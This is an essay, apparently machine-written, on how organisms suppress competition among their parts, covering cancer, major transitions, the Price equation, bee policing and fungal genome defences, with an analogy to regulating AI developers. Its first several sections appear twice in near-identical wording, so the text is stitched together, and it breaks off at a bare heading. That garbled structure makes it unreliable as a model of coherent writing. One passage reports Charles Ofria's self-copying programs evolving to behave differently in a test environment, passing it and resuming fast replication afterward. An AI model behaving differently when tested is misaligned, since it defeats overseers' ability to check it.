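# The Costs of Suppressing Lower-Level Variation: Lost Adaptability and Overreach in Biology and AI Governance

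## What it means to suppress variation at a lower level

Living things are organized in nested layers, with genes inside genomes, genomes inside cells, cells inside bodies and, in ants, termites and some bees, bodies inside colonies. The parts at each layer descend from ancestors that once reproduced on their own. They still differ slightly from one another, and some can still multiply at the expense of the rest. The whole lasts only if something limits that competition. Suppressing lower-level variation means limiting it, whether by keeping the parts alike or by stopping the ones that deviate.

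Large organisms could not exist without suppressing lower-level variation, but doing so has drawbacks, some of which biologists have measured. Several authors have recently applied the same theory to artificial intelligence, where governments are deciding how tightly to restrain the companies that build advanced systems.

### Selection inside a body and among bodies

Natural selection works on any units that vary, pass their differences on and multiply at different rates. Animals in a population meet these conditions, and so do the cells inside one animal. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes an animal as an individual that is also a "colony" of cells. A human body begins as one fertilised egg. Every later cell division can introduce a copying error, so an adult is a population of nearly, but not exactly, identical cells.

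Suppose one skin cell acquires a mutation that makes it divide faster. Its descendants become more common in the skin through lower-level selection, whether or not this helps the body. Selection also acts among bodies, and it works against the mutation because a body that dies young of a tumour leaves fewer offspring than one whose cells stay in check. The Price equation quantifies the balance by dividing evolutionary change into a part from selection among groups (here, bodies) and a part from selection within them (here, among cells).

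Selection among cells and selection among bodies often favor the same traits, though. Howe and colleagues point out that most mutations probably damage the cell that carries them, and that competition among cells removes such cells, which benefits the body. The danger is the occasional mutation that helps the cell and harms the body. A body that stopped all competition among its cells would avoid that danger but lose a way of removing defective cells.

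Cancer is the standard example of lower-level selection escaping suppression, but it is an atypical one. In biology, a cheater multiplies by withholding its contribution to the whole, and a successful cheater passes this trait on. Most tumours cannot pass it on beyond their host because they die with it. They have only one host's lifetime in which to evolve, whereas selection has shaped the body's defences over a great many generations. The exceptions are contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, which spread between animals. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, counts these as evolving populations in their own right.

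The biologist David Sloan Wilson writes in a 2024 essay for ProSocial World that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

### Major transitions

In a major transition, formerly independent units become parts of a new kind of individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry built this idea into a general account of the history of life in the 1990s. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) reduces it to two conditions. The parts must have lost the ability to reproduce except as members of the whole, and there must be so little conflict within the whole that it behaves as a single organism. Animals and plants meet both conditions, as does the complex cell they are made of, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another.

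Slime moulds show that even a group of nearly identical cells can fail to suppress competition among its members. *Dictyostelium* amoebae live alone and gather into a body when conditions turn harsh. Some cells form a sterile stalk, which lifts the others up to disperse as spores. In nature the gathering cells have an average relatedness of 0.98, where 1 means perfect clones. Howe and colleagues report that some lineages still produce more than their share of the spores. Average relatedness hides the problem because a new mutation is by definition absent from the other cells, so relatedness at that gene is zero. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only where the group grows by division and the daughter cells stay together.

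### How a whole restrains its parts

Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, list fourteen biological arrangements that bring the interests of parts and whole closer together. The main ones, with programmed cell death added, are these:

- A single-cell bottleneck starts each new body from one cell, so that all its cells begin as clones and any mutant lineage from the parent ends up in a body of its own.
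- Early separation of the germline (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) leaves a mutation in skin or liver with no route into the next generation.
- One-parent inheritance passes on mitochondria, the energy-producing structures that carry their own DNA, from only one parent, usually the mother, and so prevents two unlike populations of them from competing inside one cell.
- Fair meiosis gives the two copies of each gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, because other genes suppress the ones that rig the draw.
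- Policing detects and stops parts that gain at the expense of the whole, as when worker bees eat eggs that other workers have laid.
- Programmed cell death makes a damaged or misplaced cell dismantle itself before it can multiply.

West and colleagues conclude that active repression of competition played a relatively minor part at many key points in the major evolutionary transitions, because the way groups formed had already removed most of the conflict. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma went further in a 2022 book and gave conflict a minimal role in the origin of these transitions.

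Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for the first multicellular bodies, which were tiny clones, and adds that they had inherited solutions to older conflicts, such as control of DNA that copies itself around the genome. He rejects the claim for insect colonies. When a worker mates and replaces the queen, the colony raises the worker's offspring instead of her siblings. She is related to both by 0.5, so she loses nothing. But the old queen gets grandchildren (0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25 in termites, 0.375 in ants, bees and wasps) instead of siblings. This creates a conflict that would not arise in a clone. I think most readers would find Bourke's argument stronger, at least for groups whose members are not identical.

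## What it means to suppress variation at a lower level

Living things are organized in nested layers. Genes sit inside genomes, genomes inside cells, cells inside bodies and, in ants, termites and some bees, bodies inside colonies. The parts at each layer descend from ancestors that once reproduced on their own. They still differ a little, and some can multiply at the expense of the rest. A whole lasts only if something limits that competition. Suppressing lower-level variation means limiting it, whether by keeping the parts alike or by stopping the ones that deviate.

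Large organisms could not exist without suppression, but it has costs, and biologists have measured some of them. Several authors have recently applied the same theory to artificial intelligence, where governments are deciding how tightly to restrain the companies that build advanced systems.

### Selection inside a body and among bodies

Natural selection works on any units that vary, pass their differences on and multiply at different rates. Animals in a population meet these conditions, and so do the cells inside one animal. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes an animal as an individual that is also a "colony" of cells. A human body begins as one fertilised egg. Every later cell division can introduce a copying error, so an adult is a population of nearly identical cells with scattered differences.

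If a skin cell acquires a mutation that makes it divide faster, its descendants become more common in the skin, whether or not this helps the body. This is lower-level selection, which acts among cells. Selection also acts among bodies, because a body that dies young of a tumour leaves fewer offspring than one whose cells stay in check. The Price equation measures these opposing effects by dividing evolutionary change into a part from selection among groups and a part from selection within them.

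Competition among cells often benefits the body, though. Howe and colleagues point out that most mutations probably damage the cell that carries them, and competition removes these damaged cells. But an occasional mutation helps the cell and harms the body. A body that shut down all competition among its cells would avoid that danger but lose a way of clearing out defective cells.

Cancer is the standard example of lower-level selection escaping control, but it is an unusual one. In biology, a cheater multiplies by withholding its contribution to the whole, and a successful cheater passes this trait on. Most tumours cannot, because they die with their host. They have only that host's lifetime in which to evolve, while selection has had a great many generations to work on the body's defences. Contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams are exceptions because they spread from one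 animal to the next. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, counts these as evolving populations in their own right.

In a 2024 essay for ProSocial World, the biologist David Sloan Wilson states the general rule that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

### Major transitions

In a major transition, formerly independent units become parts of a new kind of individual. In the 1990s, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry built the idea into a general account of the history of life. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reduce it to two conditions. The parts must have lost the ability to reproduce except as members of the whole, and the whole must have so little internal conflict that it can count as a single organism. Animals and plants meet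 both conditions, as does the complex cell from which both are built, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another.

Slime moulds show that a group can come close to suppressing variation among its cells and still fail. *Dictyostelium* amoebae live alone and gather into a body when conditions turn harsh. Some cells form a sterile stalk, and others become the spores that disperse. In nature the gathering cells have an average relatedness of 0.98, on a scale where perfect clones score 1. Even so, Howe and colleagues report that a trait can spread if it gives a cell lineage more than its share of the spores. This can happen despite the high average because a new mutation is absent from the other cells, so relatedness at that one gene is zero. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only where the group grows by division and the daughter cells stay together.

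### How a whole restrains its parts

Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, list fourteen biological arrangements that bring the interests of parts and whole closer together. The main ones, with programmed cell death added, are these:

- A single-cell bottleneck starts each new body from one cell, so that all its cells begin as clones and any mutant lineage from the parent ends up in a body of its own.
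- Early separation of the germline (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) leaves a mutation in skin or liver with no route into the next generation.
- One-parent inheritance passes on mitochondria, the energy-producing structures that carry their own DNA, from only one parent, usually the mother, and so keeps two unlike populations of them from competing inside one cell.
- Fair meiosis gives the two copies of each gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, because other genes suppress the ones that rig the draw.
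- Policing detects and stops parts that gain at the expense of the whole, as when worker bees eat eggs that other workers have laid.
- Programmed cell death makes a damaged or misplaced cell dismantle itself before it can multiply.

West and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for actively repressing competition played a relatively minor part at many key points in the major evolutionary transitions. How groups formed mattered more, because a group that grows from one cell has little conflict to repress. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma went further in a 2022 book and gave conflict a minimal role in the origin of major transitions.

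Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for the first multicellular bodies, which were tiny clones, though he notes that they had inherited solutions to older conflicts inside the genome. He disputes it for insect colonies. In a species with ordinary two-parent inheritance, such as a termite, a worker that mates and replaces the queen raises offspring instead of siblings. Her relatedness to both is 0.5, so she loses nothing. But the old queen gets grandchildren (0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25) instead of siblings (0.5), so they have reason to resist. Boomsma answers that the ancestral colonies were closed to outside mates, which would rule out such takeovers. Bourke replies that nobody has established this.

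Suppression can also lead to the evolution of ways to evade it. Rainey (2023), an essay in the Max Planck Society's magazine, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processor time. Ofria moved each mutant into a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Mutants soon appeared that paused in the test environment, passed the test, and resumed copying once back in the main population. When Ofria varied the test environment at random, the programs evolved ways to hedge against that too.

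### Curbing selfishness and curbing variation

In this literature, "selfish" describes a part whose traits increase its own reproduction while harming the whole, and it implies no motive. A whole can reduce selfishness without making its parts more alike, and the items in the list above differ on this point. A bottleneck reduces selfishness by making the cells of a body identical, whereas policing leaves the parts as varied as before and removes the gain from cheating. Ryan and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that policing changes the game the parts play but not who plays with whom.

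*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a worked example of this suppression. Two players each cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are years in jail. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. A lone defector goes free while the other player serves three. Defecting therefore shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other player does. Harré then adds a penalty of λ × k years for defecting, where k counts a player's defections and λ sets the severity. Against a cooperator, a player now serves λk years for defecting and 1 for cooperating. Against a defector, the sentences are 2 + λk and 3. Once λk exceeds 1, cooperation is the better choice in both cases. With λ at 0.4, that happens when k reaches three. The rule leaves any other differences between the players alone.

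Biologists find the two methods in different kinds of groups. *The evolution of competition and policing* cites theory and data from wasps in which policing is heaviest where group members are least related. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, describe general models in which more diverse groups have more policing. Human societies may be another case. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, propose that early human groups suppressed competition among their members while their shared stock of knowledge and technique grew quickly. This is a reconstruction of the distant past, so it shows only that the combination is plausible.

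Selfish variation is less cleanly separated from other variation in practice than in Harré's game, where defection is visible by definition. A body has only indirect signs that a cell will found a tumour, such as damage or unusual growth, and a defence that acts on those signs will stop some harmless cells. A harder problem is that the same variant can be both selfish and useful. Rainey describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited simple groups came, under the right conditions, to serve as the groups' means of reproduction, something like a germline. Perfect policing would have removed these mutants before they could take on that role.

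### Four costs of suppression

The most obvious cost of suppressing variation is that useful new variants are never tested. A genome that silences all newly arrived DNA will silence the rare helpful stretch along with the many harmful ones.

Suppressing variation may also leave worn-out parts in place. Competition among cells tends to replace weak cells with vigorous ones, so a body that suppresses this competition keeps more senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing or lost their vigour. Allowing more competition would clear them, but it would also give fast-growing mutants more room.

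Dependence builds up more slowly. A part that lives long enough inside a whole loses abilities it no longer uses, until it cannot survive outside. The aphid and *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside it, cannot survive apart. West and colleagues treat this mutual dependence as half of what defines a major transition, so every successful transition includes it. It is still a drawback, because it ties the whole to a partner that may be deteriorating.

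Defences also attack parts that have done no harm. In autoimmune disease, for example, the immune system destroys the body's own healthy tissue. As a detector's sensitivity (the share of real threats it catches) rises, its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone) tends to fall.

### AI developers as the parts

In the proposed parallel, AI developers take the place of cells, and a regulator or an international treaty takes the place of the body. Developers vary in their methods and compete for customers, money and staff. A company that skips safety work to ship sooner may grow faster than its rivals while everyone else bears the risk, much as a mutant cell spreads through tissue. That is the case for restraint. The four costs suggest what too much restraint might do:

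| Cost in biology | Hypothesis about AI developers |
|---|---|
| Useful novelty is blocked | Licences written around current methods keep out unfamiliar ones, some of them safer |
| Worn-out parts are not replaced | Rules that new firms cannot afford to meet protect weak incumbents |
| Parts become dependent and cannot leave | Developers and safety researchers come to rely on the authority's computers, data or approval |
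| Harmless parts are attacked | Enforcement stops models or research that posed no danger |

Harré comes closest to this picture among writers who apply multilevel selection (selection at several levels at once) to AI governance. One of his tables pairs the gene or cell with the "person or firm", though most of his analysis concerns people and AI systems working inside firms. He wants rules that curb destructive competition but leave room for experiment, drawn from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. He also prefers many overlapping centres of governance to one. He argues that several jurisdictions trying different rules should find workable ones sooner, and that scattered veto points are harder to capture.

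Other authors identify different lower-level parts. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI systems might fuse into a new unit of selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, treat AI systems as the evolving units and propose controls on their replication. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they want AI "reproduction" under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", whereas Harré prefers many centres. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close a dangerous evolutionary regime is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle and cites experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept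 the framing but say that regulators cannot use it until someone defines measurable thresholds.

Related theories have led some authors to recommend a single centre and others to recommend many, partly because they have different parts in mind. The parallel between biology and AI governance suggests hypotheses about AI governance but is not evidence for them. Harré himself calls the link between biological and economic regulation "a general analogy".

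There are also specific reasons to be cautious about the comparison with biology. West and colleagues class human societies as meeting neither condition for a major transition, because their members can reproduce outside any particular group and conflict among them persists. Rainey adds that selection can shape wholes only if the wholes themselves replicate, vary and leave offspring that resemble them. A regulator does not meet these conditions. Bodies do, and selection has shaped their defences over hundreds of millions of years. A single global treaty has no competitors and no offspring, so no comparable process has shaped its rules. However, its drafters can foresee problems and amend the text, which no genome can do. Ideas also move between firms when staff change jobs or publish, so a method that one company has to drop may survive at another. Evidence about firms, regulators and AI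 systems is needed to establish whether the four costs appear among AI developers and how large they are.

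## Does suppressing internal conflict make evolution slower or faster?

Suppressing internal conflict can slow evolution or speed it up, depending largely on how new groups begin. A body that prevents its cells from outcompeting one another also prevents a useful mutation from spreading among them. But if new bodies grow from single cells, a few will consist entirely of cells with the mutation. Selection among bodies can then favour the mutation about as strongly as selection among cells would have.

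### The two-level Price equation

Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, credits Price himself with the version of the equation that separates selection among groups from selection within them. In the notation of *The Price Equation Program*, it is:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

- p is the variant's share of one group, and Δp̄ is the change over one generation in its average share across all groups.
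- w is a group's output of offspring divided by the average output of all groups.
- Cov(w, p) is the covariance between output and share across groups. It is positive when groups with more of the variant produce more offspring, and it measures selection among groups.
- E(wΔp) is the average change in the variant's share inside groups, with productive groups counting for more. It measures selection within groups, together with anything else that alters the share there, such as new mutation.

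A whole that completely suppresses internal competition sets the last term to zero. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) shows that if there is no selection within groups, the change in average group fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so selection then cannot lower average group fitness. Suppression therefore keeps selection working in the whole's favor, but it may slow evolution.

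### A useful variant in one group of a hundred

Suppose a population has 100 groups of equal size. A variant makes up 1% of one group and is absent from the rest, so its overall share is 0.01%. Each carrier leaves 1.1 times as many offspring as a non-carrier.

If carriers can spread inside their group, their share of it after one generation is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.99), or 1.0989%, an increase of about 9.9%. The group also produces 0.1% more offspring than its neighbours, so the variant's overall share grows by 10%.

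If the group instead holds the variant's internal share at 1%, the carriers' extra output still makes the group 0.1% more productive. The variant has no other advantage left, so its overall share grows by about 0.1% a generation. A tenfold rise then takes about 2,400 generations, compared with about 24 when the variant can spread freely within the group. The variant's overall share also can't exceed 1%, because even if descendants of its group replaced all the others, each of those groups would still be 99% non-carriers.

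A single-cell bottleneck removes that ceiling. When a carrier founds a new group, every member inherits the variant, and the whole group is 10% more productive. If one group in 100 is of this kind, the variant's overall share rises from 1% to 1.0989% in a generation, again an increase of about 9.9%, without any selection inside groups.

| Arrangement | Growth from selection among groups | Growth from selection within groups | Total |
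|---|---|---|---|
| Free spread inside the group | 0.1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Internal spread blocked | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Internal spread blocked, whole group founded by one carrier | 9.9% | 0 | 9.9% |

The bottleneck exposes harmful variants to selection in the same way. A cheater does well while it has cooperative neighbours to exploit, but a group descended from one cheater has no cooperators to exploit, so it performs badly.

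The weakness of this arrangement is that chance decides which variants are passed on. If 1% of the cells in the original group carry the variant, and the group leaves ten new groups, each founded by one randomly drawn cell, there is about a 90% chance that none of the new groups will have it. A bottleneck gives a few new variants a full trial but discards most of them untested. In bacteria that live inside insects, repeated bottlenecks also let harmful mutations build up.

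The terms of the equation divide up the total change but do not always identify its causes. In the example, the variant helps only its carriers, yet the among-group term is positive because a group with more carriers has a higher average output. Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, point out that the equation can disagree with contextual analysis, the other main statistical method for dividing fitness between individuals and groups.

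### Early germlines and the number of cell types

A bottleneck can expose mutations only in cells that can found a new body, and an early germline excludes most cells. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germline aside after only four cell divisions. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, keeps stem cells throughout its body that contribute to both the germline and other tissues, and it often reproduces by budding off a many-celled miniature adult. If preventing offspring from inheriting mutations in body cells greatly slowed innovation, we would expect animals like the worm to be simpler than animals like *Hydra*.

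In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) tested the relationship across 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. They counted a germline as early if it separated before reproduction and adult stem cells then produced cells for either the germline or the rest of the body, but not both. They counted a bottleneck as strict if they found no report of the organism reproducing by budding or fragmentation. Their statistical models accounted for shared ancestry, since related species resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the trait under study.

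Lineages with early germlines had more cell types relative to their number of cells. Strict bottlenecks were not associated with more cells or more cell types, although they tended to occur in the same lineages as early germlines. An occasional bottleneck may be enough to keep conflict low, which would explain why species that mostly bud do not have fewer cells or cell types. The classification is also imperfect, because a species that rarely fragments or is little studied can appear to always pass through a single cell.

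The germline result depends on the animal data. The Bayesian counterpart of a p-value was 0.012 for all lineages and 0.018 for animals alone, but 0.669 for everything except animals. Only five groups in the data have early germlines. Four are animal groups, which the reconstruction traces to a single origin. The fifth is a group of green algae, which did not become notably more complex after early germlines evolved. With so few independent origins, some other feature of animals could explain the pattern.

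Besides reducing conflict, an early germline might free other cells to specialise, because they no longer need to be able to produce eggs or sperm. In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues describe a related benefit in the same green algae, whose cells cannot swim and divide at the same time for long. Every *Gonium* cell has to switch between the two tasks, while *Volvox*, which forms larger groups with more cell types, has different cells for each.

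The number of cell types measures complexity and is only weak evidence about speed. The closest evidence on speed that Howe and colleagues cite comes from amphibians. Species whose eggs already contain the instructions for forming the germline have split into new species faster than those whose germline forms later, through signals between cells. But the genes that control development have not evolved faster in the species with the earlier germline. The comparative evidence therefore counts against the idea that an early germline prevents complex innovation, but it doesn't show that an early germline speeds innovation up.

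### What happens when conflict continues

Unsuppressed conflict also affects adaptation. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) studies this effect by extending a model that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930. Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point. Mutations move the organism at random, and selection keeps the moves that bring it closer to the optimum.

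Rautiala and Gardner gave the model two optima, one for each of two parties inside the organism. The parties could be genes from the mother and genes from the father, which sometimes benefit from different amounts of growth in the offspring. Each mutation serves one party and succeeds if it brings the organism closer to that party's optimum.

The organism never settles on a stable trait value. For example, suppose the maternal optimum is 0, the paternal optimum is 10, and the trait starts at 4. A paternal mutation succeeds if it lands closer to 10 than 4 is, so anywhere between 4 and 16. If it lands at 15, a maternal mutation can then succeed anywhere between −15 and 15, and it might land at −14. Both parties are now much farther from their optima than they were at the start, although each mutation helped the party it served. If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is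 at least as likely to land outside the range between the optima as inside it.

Conflict also harms traits the parties agree on, because a mutation that moves the disputed trait far enough in one party's favour can succeed even if it makes other traits worse. The organism's average distance from the optimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits, so it is about twice as far with eight traits as with two. When the parties are equally powerful and there are at least two traits, each would do better on average if it gave up all control and let the organism settle at its rival's optimum. Neither does, because giving up control would immediately leave it worse off.

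A population in this state keeps evolving without getting any better. Suppression prevents some of this wasteful change, so the rate of change is a poor test of whether suppression is harmful. In the model, the damage is greatest when the parties are evenly matched and shrinks as one gains control, which favours suppression.

But in the model, this damage can also be prevented without ending the conflict. If each mutation affects only one trait, the undisputed traits reach their optima and stay there while the conflict over the disputed trait continues. Rautiala and Gardner conclude that this separation of traits, which they call modularity, was crucial to the major transitions. Their model has exactly two parties and highly simplified mutations, so it shows how conflict can cause this kind of damage but not how much it has caused in any real organism.

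### Suppressing the effects of mutations

An organism can also suppress the visible effects of genetic variation without suppressing the variation itself. Many animals develop in nearly the same way despite small genetic differences. The number of bristles on part of a fruit fly's back, for instance, hardly varies within a species, though it differs between species. Biologists call this insensitivity to mutation "robustness."

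*The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) simulates populations of 10,000 organisms. Each organism has 10,000 genes, and the combination of genes that are on or off determines which of 1,000 cell types it has. Its fitness is the proportion of cell types that match what the environment favours. Robustness is the probability that a single mutation leaves a given cell type unchanged, so at a robustness of 0.99 a mutation alters ten of the 1,000 cell types on average.

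In a constant environment, more robust populations were fitter. Populations that began with the ideal set of cell types kept an average fitness of 0.999 at a robustness of 0.9996 but fell to 0.959 at a robustness of 0.9960. After a sudden change in the environment, the less robust populations adapted faster and reached a higher fitness, because the highly robust ones could produce only a narrow range of bodies.

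Loosening helped only up to a point. Jiang and colleagues found that at a robustness of 0.9775, populations improved quickly at first and then stalled, and almost no further mutations took over. Each mutation changed more than 20 cell types, and the harm to some usually cancelled the benefit to others. The capacity to adapt peaked at a robustness of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in an earlier model without this layered structure.

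The constraint in this model arises because one gene affects many parts at once. Conflict cannot explain it, since the cells never compete. A body without internal conflict would still face the constraint, and some of the conservatism of complex organisms probably comes from genes affecting many parts rather than from suppression.

Robustness can also speed up adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a different colour. The strong selection had produced proteins that folded more reliably and so tolerated mutations better. These proteins evolved the new colour more quickly because fewer of the mutations on the way to it broke them.

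### Selecting lineages for their ability to adapt

The models leave open whether selection among groups can improve the capacity to adapt, which biologists call evolvability. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested this over three years with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an unshaken vial, bacteria that overproduce cellulose form a mat at the surface. Mutants can then thrive in the mat without making cellulose. These mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which gives mat-formers the advantage again.

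The researchers required each lineage to evolve back and forth between the two types. After three or six days of growth, they spread a sample from the vial on a plate and looked for colonies of the other type. If they found any, they used a single colony to start the next vial. If not, the lineage died and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. They ran four populations of eight lineages each.

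In two populations, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, with mutation rates across the genome about 300 and 350 times the normal level. Another population died out at the 48th switch. A single lineage took over the remaining population after a seven-letter stretch of DNA near the start of one regulatory gene began to duplicate. An extra copy disables the gene and removing it restores the gene, so the lineage could change back and forth between the two types. Repeats also make copying errors more likely, and as they accumulated, the mutation rate at this spot rose about 10,000-fold while the rate elsewhere did not change. The extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

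Barnett and colleagues then started 32 new lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the repeat and gave them only 24 hours for each switch. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing the extra copy failed to make the next one and died. The survivors had added copies, and after ten switches some had 16 extra.

Rapid switching also apparently gave cells more time to adapt to the rest of their surroundings. During the six-day phase, 21% of the switches that used the repeat came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. Two of these mutations together raised the fitness of mat-forming cells by about 40%.

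The experiment supports the part of the worked example in which whole groups descend from single cells. Each new vial began with one genotype, so lineages differed from one another and selection could act on those differences. But cells still competed inside the vials. Each switch depended on a new mutant multiplying at its neighbours' expense until it was common enough to appear on the plate. Without that competition, most lineages would probably have failed. In this case, evolvability came from selection among both cells and lineages, with regular bottlenecks between rounds.

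The conditions were also unusually favourable. Barnett and colleagues describe their regime as contrived because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages. Only one of the four populations evolved the local switch. They argue that disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they must repeatedly evade an immune system, and such bacteria carry many mutation-prone repeats of the same kind. Evolvability can also matter when no experimenter is replacing lineages. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports that in a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

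### Honeybees: diverse workers under strict policing

A honeybee colony restrains conflict without making its members genetically alike. The queen mates with many males, so her workers include both full sisters and half-sisters. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs. These eggs can develop into males, but policing workers eat them.

The mixture of fathers gives workers a reason to police. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons, 0.375 to a full sister's sons and 0.125 to a half-sister's sons. If the queen has mated once, all the workers are full sisters, and each is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. If more than two males have fathered equal numbers of workers, each worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons on average, and does better when the colony raises the queen's sons. With ten fathers,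 for example, average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15.

Policing restricts one route by which new variants reach the next generation. Males have no father, so the queen's sons carry none of her mates' genes. A useful variant from one of those mates can leave the colony only through a new queen or a worker's son, and policing removes most workers' sons.

The route through new queens stays open because workers cannot reliably favor their full sisters. Each worker would benefit from raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as queens, but Bourke notes that workers cannot effectively tell the two apart, so this potential conflict does not break out. A variant carried by one of ten fathers should therefore reach roughly a tenth of the new queens. Rautiala and Gardner's model suggests why this ignorance may benefit everyone, since parties that cannot identify their closer kin have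 less reason to favor different outcomes for the colony.

Bourke measures the harm from conflict by how much it reduces the group's productivity. By that standard, the honeybee arrangement benefits the colony if having a varied workforce whose members don't lay eggs adds more to productivity than policing takes away, including the loss of any of the queen's eggs that workers destroy by mistake. Relatedness explains why workers police, but not how large these gains and losses are.

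## Genome defences that block useful genes

Genome defences make mistakes, as worker bees do when they destroy one of the queen's eggs. Biologists can count the defences' mistakes by sequencing DNA. These defences act against mobile genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy or move themselves. Transposons do this within a genome, while plasmids (usually small rings of DNA) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) travel from cell to cell.

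### Why useful genes resemble parasites

*Selfish genetic elements, genetic conflict, and evolutionary innovation* (Werren, 2011) describes several ways transposons harm their hosts. A transposon can land inside a gene and break it. Copies at different places can recombine, deleting or rearranging stretches of chromosome. The cell also uses resources to read elements that do nothing for it. Transposons make up about 40% of the human genome but only 3% of the pufferfish genome.

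Like a body's defences against tumours, a genome's defences can rely only on indirect signs, mainly that a sequence is repeated or came from outside. Two of the main ways a genome gains new genes also produce these signs. In gene duplication, a cell accidentally copies a gene twice, and one copy can keep the old function while the other changes and perhaps gains a new one. In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium picks up genes from another cell, often on a plasmid or phage.

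### Repeat-induced point mutation in *Neurospora*

The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* has an unusually destructive defence against repeats. It works during sexual reproduction, in four steps:

1. Cells of opposite mating types fuse, but for a while their nuclei stay separate. The defence acts in this interval, just before the nuclei merge.
2. The cell detects sequences that occur more than once. Two copies must match over at least about 400 DNA letters and be more than roughly 80% identical.
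3. The cell changes many of the Cs in both copies to Ts, mostly where the C comes before an A. A single sexual cycle can alter up to 30% of the C–G pairs in a duplicated stretch.
4. The cell often attaches methyl groups to the mutated DNA as well, which silences it.

The preference for a C before an A makes the damage worse because it turns the three-letter codes CAA and CAG into TAA and TAG, which signal the cell to stop building a protein. In computer simulations, each copy of a duplicated gene had an 80% chance of acquiring such a stop signal after one round. By the time the copies had fallen below 85% similarity, the chance was 99.5%. The original gene is damaged as much as the duplicate, so offspring can end up with no working version.

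The defence is extremely effective against transposons. Geneticists who sequenced the genome found no intact mobile elements. More than 97% of the repeats longer than 400 letters carried the defence's characteristic mutations, and 46% of the repetitive DNA consisted of recognisable remains of mobile elements.

The same defence has left *Neurospora* with very few closely related genes. Only eight of its roughly 10,000 genes have a match elsewhere in the genome that is more than 80% identical, compared with a sizeable share of genes in other sequenced organisms with complex cells. *Neurospora* has about as many sugar transporter genes as baker's yeast, but only the yeast's include very recent duplicates. Most or all of *Neurospora*'s gene families probably date from before the defence arose, and duplication has created almost no new genes since then.

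Some repeated sequences escape the defence. The genome holds between 175 and 200 copies of a long block of genes for ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. These copies survive inside one special region of the chromosomes, while stray copies elsewhere carry the mutations. Another ribosomal gene has 74 scattered copies, each about 120 letters long, which is too short to trigger the defence.

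Related fungi suggest that the strength of the defence matters. *Podospora anserina* has a milder version, which mutates at most an estimated 2% of the Cs when the copies lie on different chromosomes. It also spares offspring produced early. *The genome sequence of the model ascomycete fungus Podospora anserina* describes three related genes in this species that arose by duplication. In *Fusarium poae*, *Living apart together* reports many gene duplications on a set of extra chromosomes that the defence does not affect. The species differ in other ways too, but these comparisons fit the explanation.

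The missing duplicates show that one route to new genes has closed in *Neurospora*, but it is harder to judge from them how much this slows the fungus's adaptation. It still has more than twice as many genes as fission yeast, and it can acquire new functions by altering the genes it has.

### Damage outside the duplicates

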